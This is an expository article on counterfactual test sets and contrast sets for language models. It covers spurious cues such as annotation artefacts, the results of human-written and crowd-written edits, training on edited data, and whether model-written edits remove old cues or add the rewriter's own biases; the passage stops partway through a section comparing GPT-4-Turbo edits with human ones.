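# Do Model-Written Counterfactual Test Sets Remove Spurious Cues or Add the Rewriter's Own Biases?

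## What a counterfactual test set is and which cues it is meant to remove

A counterfactual test set is a collection of test items for a language model in which every item is paired with at least one edited version that differs in one chosen respect. If the test asks whether a film review is positive, the edited version might reverse the verdict but keep the plot, the actors and the length the same. A model that relies on the verdict will change its answer, while one that has learned to treat the word "horror" as a sign of a bad review will give both versions the same answer and get one wrong. People wrote these edits by hand when the method spread around 2019 and 2020. Language models now write most of them, which is faster and much cheaper, but their own writing habits can end up in the test.

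The method exists because datasets contain spurious cues, which are features that predict the right answer in a particular dataset but have no bearing on why the answer is right. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that diagnoses patients from their written records. Hospitals differ in how common a disease is and in how staff format notes, so formatting helps to predict the diagnosis in the training records but not at a new hospital. What counts as spurious is partly a human decision. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) informally defines a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter".

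### Answering without the premise

The best-known case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) dates from 2015 and holds about 550,000 sentence pairs. To create them, crowd workers read a photo caption (the premise) and wrote three sentences (the hypotheses). One had to be definitely true given the caption (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). Since the label describes a relation between two sentences, nobody should be able to recover it from the hypothesis alone.

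Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using counts of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly, against 34.3% for always giving the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0% with a small neural network. It beat the most-common-label baseline on six of the ten inference datasets they tested. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and its successor MultiNLI, where people had written the hypotheses on request, although the network also beat the baseline by 21 percentage points on one automatically built dataset.

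Sorting the hypotheses by label brings out the habits behind these figures. To write something that a caption entails, workers generalised: a dog became an animal, a guitar an instrument, an exact number "at least" or "some". For a neutral sentence they added a motive that no photograph could show. For a contradiction they negated the caption or put its subject to sleep, which rules out almost any activity. Poliak and colleagues measured how far a word *w* gives away a label *l* by the share of its occurrences that fall under that label:

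p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

All 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in hypotheses labeled contradiction, as were 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping". Hypothesis length was also a cue. Neutral hypotheses had a median of nine tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer, perhaps because workers often wrote them by deleting words from the caption.

The instructions probably made the problem worse. Their worked example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", and both words later ranked among the five most closely tied to entailment. Researchers call such traces of the writing process annotation artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that these artefacts skew the sample as a whole without making any single item wrong.

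Benchmarks newer than SNLI have the same problem. TruthfulQA is a widely used safety benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and its current version offers one true and one false answer to each of 790 questions. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) withheld the questions and gave a simple classifier six surface measurements of each answer, such as its length and its number of negation words. The classifier was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and most of the signal came from counting negations. They concede that some of this signal is arguably legitimate, because the questions are about misconceptions and the true answer often has to be a denial. In HaluEval QA, which tests whether models recognise made-up answers, the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones average 2.3.

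Beating chance on half the input is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the cues are spurious. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives a multiple-choice item with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model shown only these options might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it has worked out that the question must be about recycling. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) documents both strategies in models that reason step by step, and concludes that accuracy on the options alone cannot show that a benchmark is flawed.

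Even when a dataset contains a cue that a model could use, the model may not use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took items that a hypothesis-only model had labelled correctly and edited the context so that the correct label changed. Models trained on the full input could follow the change, even against a strong cue in the hypothesis. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and reports more mixed results, with reliance on the cue varying by task and dataset. Hiding half of the input can therefore show that a dataset contains a cue, but testing whether a model relies on it requires a counterfactual edit, which gives the model the whole input with something in it changed.

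### One item, edited in different ways

A counterfactual edit aims to change one chosen property of a text and leave the rest alone. It is label-flipping if it is meant to change the correct answer and label-preserving if it is not. An SNLI item reproduced in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) illustrates the difference. The premise describes an older man with glasses who raises his eyebrows, and the hypothesis, "The man has no glasses", contradicts it. Suppose a model follows a crude rule, predicting contradiction when a word such as "no" or "not" appears and entailment when none does.

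| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Answer under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Man with glasses | The man has no glasses | Contradiction | Contradiction (right) |
| Label-flipping edit of the premise | Man without glasses | The man has no glasses | Entailment | Contradiction (wrong) |
| Label-preserving edit of the hypothesis | Man with glasses | The man lacks glasses | Contradiction | Entailment (wrong) |
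| Label-flipping edit of the hypothesis | Man with glasses | The man wears glasses | Entailment | Entailment (right) |

The premise edit is the most powerful of these. It leaves the hypothesis unchanged, so every cue in the hypothesis (the "no", the length, the choice of nouns) is the same in both versions. A model that uses only the hypothesis must give the same answer twice, and since the correct answers differ, it must be wrong at least once. The label-preserving edit neutralises only the cue that the editor had in mind, in this case the negation word. An editor can also insert the cue instead of removing it, without changing the label. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, did this by adding the phrase "and false is not true", which contains a strong negation word, to every hypothesis in a test set.

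The last row of the table is a real edit by a crowd worker. It flipped the label but also removed the "no", so the crude rule still gives the right answer. The same effect appears in the results of Kaushik and colleagues, who collected both kinds of label-flipping edit. A classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 69.0% on the original items and 53.2% on items with an edited hypothesis, where always guessing the most common label would score 34.6%. On items with an edited premise it scored 15.4%.

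The score is that far below chance because each hypothesis appears twice, once with each of the two labels it did not have before. For the 69% of hypotheses that a hypothesis-only classifier originally got right, it now gets both versions wrong. For the other 31%, it gets exactly one of the two right, so its accuracy is about 15.5%.

### Scoring groups of edits

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) introduced the usual name for the test version of this idea, "contrast set", in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set is a test item together with small edits of it, most of which change the correct answer. Formally, given an item x with label y and a distance d between texts, the edits are a sample of labelled texts (x′, y′) with d(x, x′) < ε, usually chosen so that y′ ≠ y. In practice, Gardner and colleagues computed no distances and had people who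 knew the dataset well judge which edits were small. The edits have to be small so that any artefacts in the original remain in the edited version while the correct answer changes.

Contrast sets are scored by consistency, the share of groups of related items in which a model answers every item correctly. When the hypothesis stays fixed within a group and the label varies, a model that sees only the hypothesis can get some items right but never all of them, so its consistency is zero. CondaQA, a reading test about negation, groups each passage with a version that rewords the negation, one that changes what it applies to and one that removes it. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini answered 72.4% of questions on the original passages correctly but was consistent on only 45.9% of the full groups. People also scored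 lower on consistency, with 81.6% compared with 91.9% accuracy on the original passages. Failing a contrast set shows that a model does not have the ability in question, but passing one is weaker evidence that it does, because nobody can write every possible edit.

The rewriter is the language model that writes the edits, and the target model is the one whose behaviour the test measures. A judge model labels or scores texts, which may be the rewrites or the target model's answers. One system can fill all three roles. An off-target change is anything a rewrite alters besides the chosen property, such as length, tone, spelling, or sometimes the task itself.

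Gardner and colleagues wanted people to write the edits without any model involved, because they thought that even looking at a model's outputs biases the set towards that model's quirks. They also doubted that automatic methods could flip labels reliably, since this mostly requires a model that can already do the task. Current rewriters often can, so that objection is weaker now, but the concern about bias is greater when a model writes the edits.

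### Why a test needs cleaner edits than a training set

Researchers also add label-flipping edits of the original examples to training data, and the result is called counterfactually augmented data. In the film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues, "romantic" was associated with positive verdicts and "horror" with negative ones. Workers who reversed a verdict had no reason to change either word, so in the combined data each word appears about equally often under both labels and no longer predicts the label. The same team also tested models on its revised reviews, so label-flipping edits have been used for both training and testing from the start. Gardner and colleagues instead used contrast sets only for testing, because a model trained on them could learn simple rules that fit the edits.

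An occasional bad edit does limited harm in training. The model learns from thousands of examples, a few wrong ones tend to wash out, and a clean test afterwards will show whether any damage was done. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, cite a body of research that finds neural networks fairly robust to wrong training labels. (This covers scattered errors. A mistake that the rewriter makes every time is a pattern, and a model can learn it.)

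A test has no such safety net, because its errors go straight into the score. How much they matter depends on whether they are random. Suppose that a share e of the labels in a two-answer test is wrong, with no relation to what any model finds hard. A model with true accuracy a then scores

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With 5% wrong labels, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 86% and 77%, so the gap narrows but the order holds. The order can reverse if some models reproduce the label errors more than others. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten popular test sets. They found that larger image models reproduced the systematic errors more faithfully than smaller ones, and were marked correct for doing so. Correcting the labels did not change the rankings at the error rates they found. By their estimate, though, raising the share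 of mislabelled items in the image benchmark ImageNet by 6% would be enough to make the weaker of two models look better.

Scoring by consistency makes errors matter more, since one bad item spoils its whole group. If 5% of items are wrong at random and groups have four members, only about 81% of groups are free of errors (0.95⁴), and a perfect model cannot score much higher than that. Errors can also hide real weaknesses. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up parts of fifteen benchmarks and found that leading models still failed at elementary-school arithmetic problems. Gill and colleagues argue that imperfect synthetic data may help training but is "unacceptable for benchmarking". Namjoo and colleagues avoided rewriting TruthfulQA partly because new text needs new checks of its truth. They deleted the worst pairs instead,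 which shrank the test from 790 pairs to 476.

### What a rewrite can do to a cue

An edit may remove the cue it targets. *Competency Problems* (2021) reports that many single words predicted the answer in the original version of BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but almost none did so beyond chance after people edited the questions. An edit may also leave the old cue intact, as with the man who "wears glasses".

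Rewriting may also introduce a new cue. Feder and colleagues warn that people or programs asked to rewrite inference items without negation may settle on another shortcut. If a rewriter turns every "no" into "lacks", then "lacks" becomes the word that signals contradiction. Language models can repeat themselves in this way. When Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had three models write SNLI-style hypotheses, classifiers that saw only the hypotheses reached 86–96% accuracy. Signs of editing can also be a cue. In Kaushik and colleagues' data, a classifier could tell human-revised film reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing, though it did little or no better than the baseline on the inference pairs.

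A new cue introduced by the rewriter does not always spoil a test. If the rewriter makes both members of a pair equally formal, and formality affects the target model's two answers by the same amount, comparing the answers cancels the effect. The damage is greater when the cue differs between the members. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model treats polite requests better than rude ones, and the rewriter also makes every polite version longer. A model that responds only to length will then appear to respond to politeness, and adding more such pairs will make the wrong conclusion seem more certain.

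A new cue can also give one target model an advantage over another, for instance because that model comes from the same family as the rewriter and the phrasing is close to its own. The comparison between models may then be skewed even though each pair looks sound. Gill and colleagues found that models rank differently on model-written edits than on human-written ones, but the model-written edits were also easier, and the difference in difficulty could change the ranking by itself.

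## Experiments with edits written by people

Researchers usually compare model-written edits with human-written ones, most of which come from two projects. Gardner and colleagues had experts edit test items, and Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers for edits used in both training and testing. The expert edits exposed weaknesses that ordinary tests had missed. Training on edits gave promising results at first, but follow-up studies had mixed results. The best explanation so far is that editors make the same few kinds of change, which is also a concern for test sets.

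### Contrast sets written by experts

Gardner and colleagues covered ten datasets, on tasks from film reviews to grammar. The editors were researchers who knew a dataset well, usually the people who had built it. They listed the abilities that the dataset was supposed to test, then sampled test items and edited them with that list in mind. For DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, they added a step to the reasoning, replaced a word such as "shortest" with its opposite, or changed the order of events. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand took 17 to 50 hours. The grammar edits took 10 to 15 minutes, because few sentences could be changed in the way the editor wanted.

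For each dataset, the team took a model that was at or near the state of the art in 2020 and had seen only the original training data. All ten models did worse on the edited items. (The scores below are percentages, but the metric differs between datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.)

| Dataset and task | Model, originals | Model, edits | Model, consistency | People, originals | People, edits |
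|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2: sentences about two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | – | – |
| IMDb: verdict of a film review | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| MATRES: order of events in the news | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 | – | – |
| UD English: grammatical structure | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | – | – |
| PERSPECTRUM: arguments for or against a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| DROP: arithmetic about a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | – | – |
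| Quoref: whom or what a pronoun refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES: applying a rule to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | – | – |
| MC-TACO: how long or how often things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | – | – |

The grammar pairs test whether a parser attaches a phrase to the right word. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks". An editor changed the ending to "with great urgency", so the phrase now belongs to "demanded". The parser was right on 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edits. If its mistakes on the two were unrelated, it would get both right in about 30% of the pairs, but it did so in only 17.3%. It got exactly one right in roughly three quarters of the pairs. A parser with a fixed preference for one of the two words,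 whatever follows "with", would produce this pattern. The same kind of parser scores 95.7% on the standard benchmark for the task.

Lower scores could also mean that the edited items were harder or contained mistakes. To check, the researchers themselves answered at least 100 original items from each of four datasets, along with one edited version of each item. Nobody answered items they had written. Their scores were 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items, while the models' scores were 4.6 to 15.2 points lower on the same datasets. On Quoref, the human drop was almost half the model's, so some of that model's drop probably reflects harder or faultier items. The check left out DROP and MC-TACO, the two datasets with the largest drops, and the researchers knew what sort of edits to expect.

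Even careful editing doesn't always remove single-word cues. The expert edits removed most of them from BoolQ, but *Competency Problems*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, found them as strong as before in the film reviews. The paper attributes the difference to how often the edits changed the answer. Suppose 70% of the reviews containing a certain word are negative. If editors reverse every verdict but keep the word, 70% of the edited reviews containing it will be positive, so the word is still a cue, but for the opposite verdict. If they reverse only half of the verdicts, 50% will be positive and the word will no longer be a cue. For the typical word, the BoolQ edits changed the answer a little under half the time, while the film review edits always changed it.

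The derivation assumes that the choice of words to edit is independent of whether the label flips. The paper acknowledges that no human editing process can meet this condition and presents the result as a guideline for monitoring edits. Scoring each original together with its edit also helps, because a cue that points one way in the originals and the opposite way in the edits cancels out over the pair.

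### Training on crowd workers' edits

Kaushik and colleagues hired editors on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the final data includes edits by 518 people. They gave each of 2,500 film reviews to two workers and asked them to reverse the verdict, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. The researchers inspected every revision over four weeks, rejected about 2%, and kept one revision per review at random. For SNLI, workers revised either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels, and three more workers checked every pair. The whole study cost $10,778.

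Two people who reversed the verdict of the same review usually changed different parts of it. The researchers divided the number of positions that both editors had changed by the number that at least one had changed. This ratio averaged 25.5%, and it fell from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. There are evidently many ways to reverse a review's verdict, and any one editor uses only some of them.

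The team then trained classifiers on the originals, the revisions, and both. The table shows the accuracy of a simple linear classifier based only on which words occur, and of BERT, a 2018 language model already trained on a large amount of other text.

| Training reviews | Linear, tested on originals | Linear, tested on revisions | BERT, tested on originals | BERT, tested on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
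| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revisions | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The linear classifier trained on originals did no better than guessing on the revisions, and the one trained on revisions did little better than guessing on the originals. The editors had flipped the verdicts but left words such as "horror" in place, so a cue learned from one set misled the classifier on the other. BERT's accuracy fell much less, perhaps because the cue did not hold in its pretraining text. Training on both sets largely solved the problem, though accuracy on the originals was one or two points lower than with a training set of the same size made up only of originals.

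The mixed data also helped on other kinds of text. The researchers tested five classifiers on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the classifier did better when trained on the mixed data than on the same number of original film reviews. BERT improved from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

The inference results were similar. After training on 1,670 original pairs, BERT scored 72.2% on original test pairs and 39.7% on pairs with a revised premise. Training on revised premises instead gave 66.3% on revised premises and 50.6% on originals. Training on the originals and both kinds of revision, 8,300 pairs in total, raised accuracy on revised premises to 64.6%, compared with 44.6% for 8,300 original pairs. But these tests used only SNLI and revisions of SNLI, so they could not show whether an inference model trained on edits does better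 on text from elsewhere, as the sentiment models did.

### Equal size and equal cost

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran that test with RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT. They trained it separately on the 8,300 edited and original pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals behind the edits. On MultiNLI, which draws on a wider range of text, the edited data did no better than ordinary data of the same size. It did beat the 1,700 originals alone, so the edits were useful as extra data.

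The edits hurt performance on one test, the negation stress test, which adds "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis. The model trained with edits scored below both of the others, even though its training data included all of the smallest training set. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. They also found less variety in the edited data, which had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in ordinary data of the same size. This is to be expected, since a small edit repeats most of the original text.

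If edits are cheaper than new examples, though, equal size is the wrong comparison. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, therefore compared the two at equal cost. Crowd workers expanded about 4,000 BoolQ questions into 17,000 by changing up to four words at a time, usually to flip the answer. Let r be the price of an edit divided by the price of a new question, and let each original together with its edits form a cluster of c questions. The number of clusters C that a budget b buys, with b counted in new questions, then follows from

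b = (1 + (c − 1)r) × C

Let r be the cost of an edit divided by the cost of a new question. In clusters of one new question and three edits, a budget that would pay for 1,500 new questions buys 1,500 questions in total if r = 1, about 2,140 if r = 0.6, and about 3,000 if r is a third. When the two cost the same, edits and new questions were equally useful on two of the three test sets. At r = 0.6, the models trained on edits did 9% better on the experts' BoolQ contrast set and 4.5% better on questions from another dataset. Most of the benefit seems to come from getting more questions for the same money.

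The comparison then depends on the price of an edit relative to a new question. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edit and guessed that a new question would cost $0.60, because they did not know what BoolQ had cost. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) measured time instead. Their annotators took three to four minutes per prompt whether they wrote inference hypotheses from scratch or edited a sentence they were given, so r may be close to 1, at least for inference data.

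In the same experiment, a classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 40.4% when annotators started from a copy of the premise and 57.9% when they wrote from scratch, so editing had removed much of the cue. But the edited data was less useful for training. RoBERTa averaged 69.6 on eight other language tasks after training on it, compared with 72.2 after training on the hypotheses written from scratch. Bowman and colleagues suggest that free writing brings a creativity that helps training, and that its artefacts are a tolerable side effect. They think editing may still be useful for evaluation data. Staying close to the original controls a cue but reduces variety, and control matters more in a test.

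### Adding noise to the edited words

Kaushik and Lipton returned with other colleagues to explain why edits should help at all. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, start from a small causal model in which a hidden factor z influences a relevant feature x₁ and an irrelevant one x₂, while only x₁ affects the label y:

x₁ = bz + u₁

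x₂ = cz + u₂

y = ax₁ + u₃

Here a, b and c are constants and the u terms are random noise. In a film review, x₁ might be the reviewer's praise and x₂ the genre.

A linear regression gives x₂ no weight when both features are measured exactly, even though x₂ is correlated with the label. When x₁ is measured with error, x₂ gains weight. If the measurement error has variance s, and all the other constants and variances equal 1, their formulas give x₁ a weight of 3/(3 + 2s) and x₂ a weight of s/(3 + 2s). The weights are 1 and 0 with no error, 0.6 and 0.2 at s = 1, and equal at s = 3. A neural network's imperfect representation of a text may act like such an error, which would explain why networks rely on genre even though the praise is in the text. An edit that changes x₁ but not x₂ breaks the link between x₂ and the label.

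This suggests a test of whether editors change the relevant words. Corrupting relevant words in the training data should push a model towards irrelevant cues and make it perform much worse on new kinds of text. Corrupting irrelevant words should do less harm there and might even help. The researchers treated the words that editors had changed in film reviews as the relevant ones and replaced them with random words before training.

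Replacing all of the edited words with random ones lowered a linear classifier's accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 points on Yelp. Replacing all of the unedited words instead lowered its accuracy by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 points on Yelp. BERT fit the prediction less closely, because replacing the unedited words also lowered its accuracy on Yelp, by 13.6 points, compared with 31.4 points for the edited words.

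For natural language inference, the researchers used words that people had highlighted as the reason for a label. Replacing these words with random ones lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI from 75.6% to 53.3%, while replacing the other words lowered it only to 70.8%. However, the experiment kept only pairs with at least ten highlighted words. Highlighted words often outnumbered the rest in these pairs, so replacing all of them changed more of the text.

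Two automatic methods of picking out the important words, one based on the network's attention and the other on its sensitivity to each word, did not produce the predicted pattern. Automatic rewriting also did worse than human edits. The researchers tried four systems built to change the sentiment of a text. BERT scored between 61.8% and 78.4% on Amazon reviews after training on the systems' output, compared with 83.3% after training on human edits and 80.0% after training on unedited reviews. Those systems date from 2017 to 2020 and were far weaker than the language models that write edits now, so the ranking may no longer hold.

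### What happens to the words that editors leave alone

The noise experiments support the idea that editors change words that matter. However, an editor needs to change only enough of these words to flip the label. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) studied what happens to the ones that editors leave unchanged.

Their example has a premise about a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. An editor can turn this sentence into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, "two" appears in both members of each pair, once with each label, just as "horror" does in the film reviews. A model trained on the pairs learns that the verb decides the answer and the number is irrelevant.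 It will then accept "three children" as following from the premise, a mistake that a model trained on ordinary data might avoid.

They make the argument precise with a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The relevant features x_r and the spurious ones x_s both follow the label, with some noise:

x_r ~ N(yμ_r, I)

x_s ~ N(yμ_s, I)

The two kinds of feature have the same form, so a model fitted by least squares uses both. A complete edit shifts the relevant features by −2yμ_r, to where the opposite class lies, and leaves x_s unchanged. In the combined data, x_s is then uncorrelated with the label and its weight drops to zero, as intended.

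An incomplete edit changes only one part of the relevant features, x_r1, and leaves the other part, x_r2, unchanged. In the combined data, x_r2 is then uncorrelated with the label, as x_s is, so the model drops both. Whether incomplete edits are better than none depends on how much of the relevant signal they change. Let m = ‖μ_r1‖² be that share, and let the relevant features together be as strong as the spurious ones (‖μ_r‖ = ‖μ_s‖ = 1). The error is the mean squared gap between a model's predictions and those of an ideal model that uses all of the relevant features and none of the spurious ones, on test data where x_s no longer follows the label. Without edits, this error is 1/6.

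Joshi and He conclude that incomplete edits are worse than none if m is below about 0.767. Their proof treats x_r1 and x_r2 as uncorrelated in the test data, which can't be right, since both follow the label. Putting the missing term back gives an error of

(1 − m) / (2(1 + m))

and a threshold of exactly one half. The argument still works, but it takes narrower editing to do harm: in this setting, edits make the model worse if they change less than half of the relevant signal.

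In their main experiment, Joshi and He looked for this effect in the crowd workers' SNLI edits. They sorted the edits into six types using linguistic rules. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on every type. For comparison, they also trained it on 1,400 unedited SNLI pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase swaps | Numbers | Negation | Deletions |
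|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on word swaps or insertions helped with edits of the same type and mostly hurt with the others. The model trained on insertions scored 14 points below the plain model on negation. Training on phrase swaps did less harm, perhaps because this broad type overlaps with the others.

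Some of these differences changed with the data. When Joshi and He averaged over five different samples, the word-swap model beat the plain one on all six types, but the insertion model still trailed by nine points on negation. The harm largely disappeared when edits made up only a tenth of a larger training set. The effect was also weaker on BoolQ, where the word-swap model beat the plain one on every type and the negation model fell slightly behind on two. The experiment therefore shows that narrow edits can make a model worse on other changes, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

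The benefit of edits seems to depend on their variety. With the training set held at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MultiNLI rose as the researchers mixed in more types of edit. The benefit also depends on how much the model could have learned without the edits. Training on edited SNLI data gave higher accuracy on MultiNLI than training on plain data up to about 2,000 examples, and lower accuracy beyond that. BERT scored about the same with edits (60.2%) as without (59.7%), while the stronger RoBERTa scored lower with edits (70.0%) than without (73.8%).

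This partly explains the mixed results. Huang and colleagues used a strong model and 8,300 examples, which left little room for edits to help. The film review experiments used less data and mostly weaker models. Revising a review also tends to change several phrases, which may cover more of the relevant features than the one or two words that flip the label of a short inference pair. Two later papers, *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (2023) and *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), build on the same diagnosis and call it the "myopia phenomenon".

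### The habits of human editors

Narrow editing habits can also strengthen a cue that the edits were supposed to remove. In the original SNLI data, most hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions. In the crowd workers' edits, an even larger share of them were contradictions, presumably because adding "not" is an easy way to contradict something. Joshi and He tested models on MultiNLI items that contain a negation but are not contradictions. Models trained on unedited data reached 63.3% accuracy, while those trained on edited data reached 55.7%. On the stress test that Huang and colleagues had used, the accuracies were 57.5% and 49.6%.

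The edits also strengthened a second cue, the tendency for a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words to be entailed by it. The researchers could not measure this cue's effect on models, because both versions scored below 10% on the relevant challenge items.

Human editing does not always introduce such cues. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, having annotators start from a copy of the premise largely removed the link between negation and contradiction without creating a strong new one. These annotators were professionals who wrote hypotheses for all three labels from the same sentence, and the researchers gave them regular feedback to discourage patterns. The cues that editors leave thus depend on their instructions and supervision as well as on the editors themselves.

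The revised film reviews also contain traces of their editors. They were recognisable as revisions and easier to classify than the originals. The linear classifier reached 91.2% when trained and tested on revisions, but only 80.0% when trained and tested on originals. One likely reason is that editors used obvious words. When they made a negative review positive, the words they added most often included "great", "good", "best" and "amazing".

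Such traces differ from one group of editors to another. Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa either on the original BoolQ questions or on a similar number of questions from their crowd-edited set. Switching to the crowd-edited set raised accuracy on other crowd-edited questions from 68.7% to 78.4%, but lowered it on the experts' contrast set from 71.1% to 69.3%. Part of what the model had learned was evidently specific to the crowd workers' edits. (Training on both sets together did help with the experts' questions, raising accuracy to 76.4%.)

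Gardner and colleagues re-edited film reviews that the crowd workers had already revised, which allows a rough comparison on the same items. Their model scored 84.2% on the expert versions. The closest match in Kaushik and colleagues' results, a BERT model with almost the same accuracy on the original reviews, scored 88.3% on the crowd versions. A target model's score therefore depends somewhat on who wrote the edits, even when all the editors are human.

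*Competency Problems* argues that personal habits average out over many writers, but shared habits, such as those that come from the instructions or from common usage, do not. Hundreds of people wrote the film review and SNLI edits. Three people edited the expert version of the reviews, and one person wrote all 150 grammar edits, so personal habits had less chance to average out in the sets that best controlled for quality. A single language model that writes a whole test is closer to these small groups than to the hundreds of editors.

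The crowd workers' edits are still in use, and *PairCFR* (2024) trains on the same film reviews and inference pairs. They are a useful baseline for model-written edits but not an unbiased one, because human editors leave traces too. Finding traces of the rewriter in a model-written test therefore doesn't prove that people would have done better. A fair comparison would use human and model edits of the same items, made with the same instructions and similar checks.

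## Direct comparisons of human-written and model-written edits

Researchers automated the human editor's work one part at a time. With Polyjuice (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021), a user chose a type of change, such as negation, and a version of GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) wrote the edit. A person still had to label the result, because 40–63% of the edits, depending on the task, left the original label unchanged. CORE (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) found related sentences in a large collection of text and gave them to GPT-3 as material for the edit. NeuroCounterfactuals (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) made larger revisions, keeping the main concepts of a film review while steering the text towards the opposite verdict. Models that follow written instructions, such as ChatGPT, then made most of these techniques unnecessary.

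### Recreating two reading tests

Gill and colleagues compared human and model writing on two reading tests, CondaQA (about negation) and DROP (about arithmetic). They had GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model in April 2024, write new questions and edits for passages from both. One researcher read 16 outputs from each promising prompt and calculated the share that met the original guidelines. Once that share reached 100% or stopped improving, the same researcher judged a larger sample of at least 100 outputs.

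The table shows the percentage of valid outputs. Scope edits change what a negation applies to, affirmative edits remove the negation, and compositional edits add a reasoning step.

| Output | First prompt (16 outputs) | Final prompt (16 outputs) | Final prompt (large sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 18.7 | 81.2 | 72.8 |
| CondaQA paraphrase edits | 75.0 | 100 | 96.5 |
| CondaQA affirmative edits | 62.5 | 100 | 98.2 |
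| CondaQA scope edits | 0 | 87.5 | 88.6 |
| DROP questions | 62.5 | 100 | 88.7 |
| DROP compositional edits | 12.5 | 81.2 | 65.0 |
| DROP temporal edits | 87.5 | 87.5 | 86.0 |

The instructions written for crowd workers were mostly poor prompts, and for scope edits they produced nothing usable at first. Splitting the task into steps worked better. For a scope edit, the model first wrote a question whose answer was the thing being negated, then edited the passage to change that answer. For an affirmative edit, it identified what was negated, changed a word such as "rarely" to "often", and incorporated the result into the passage.

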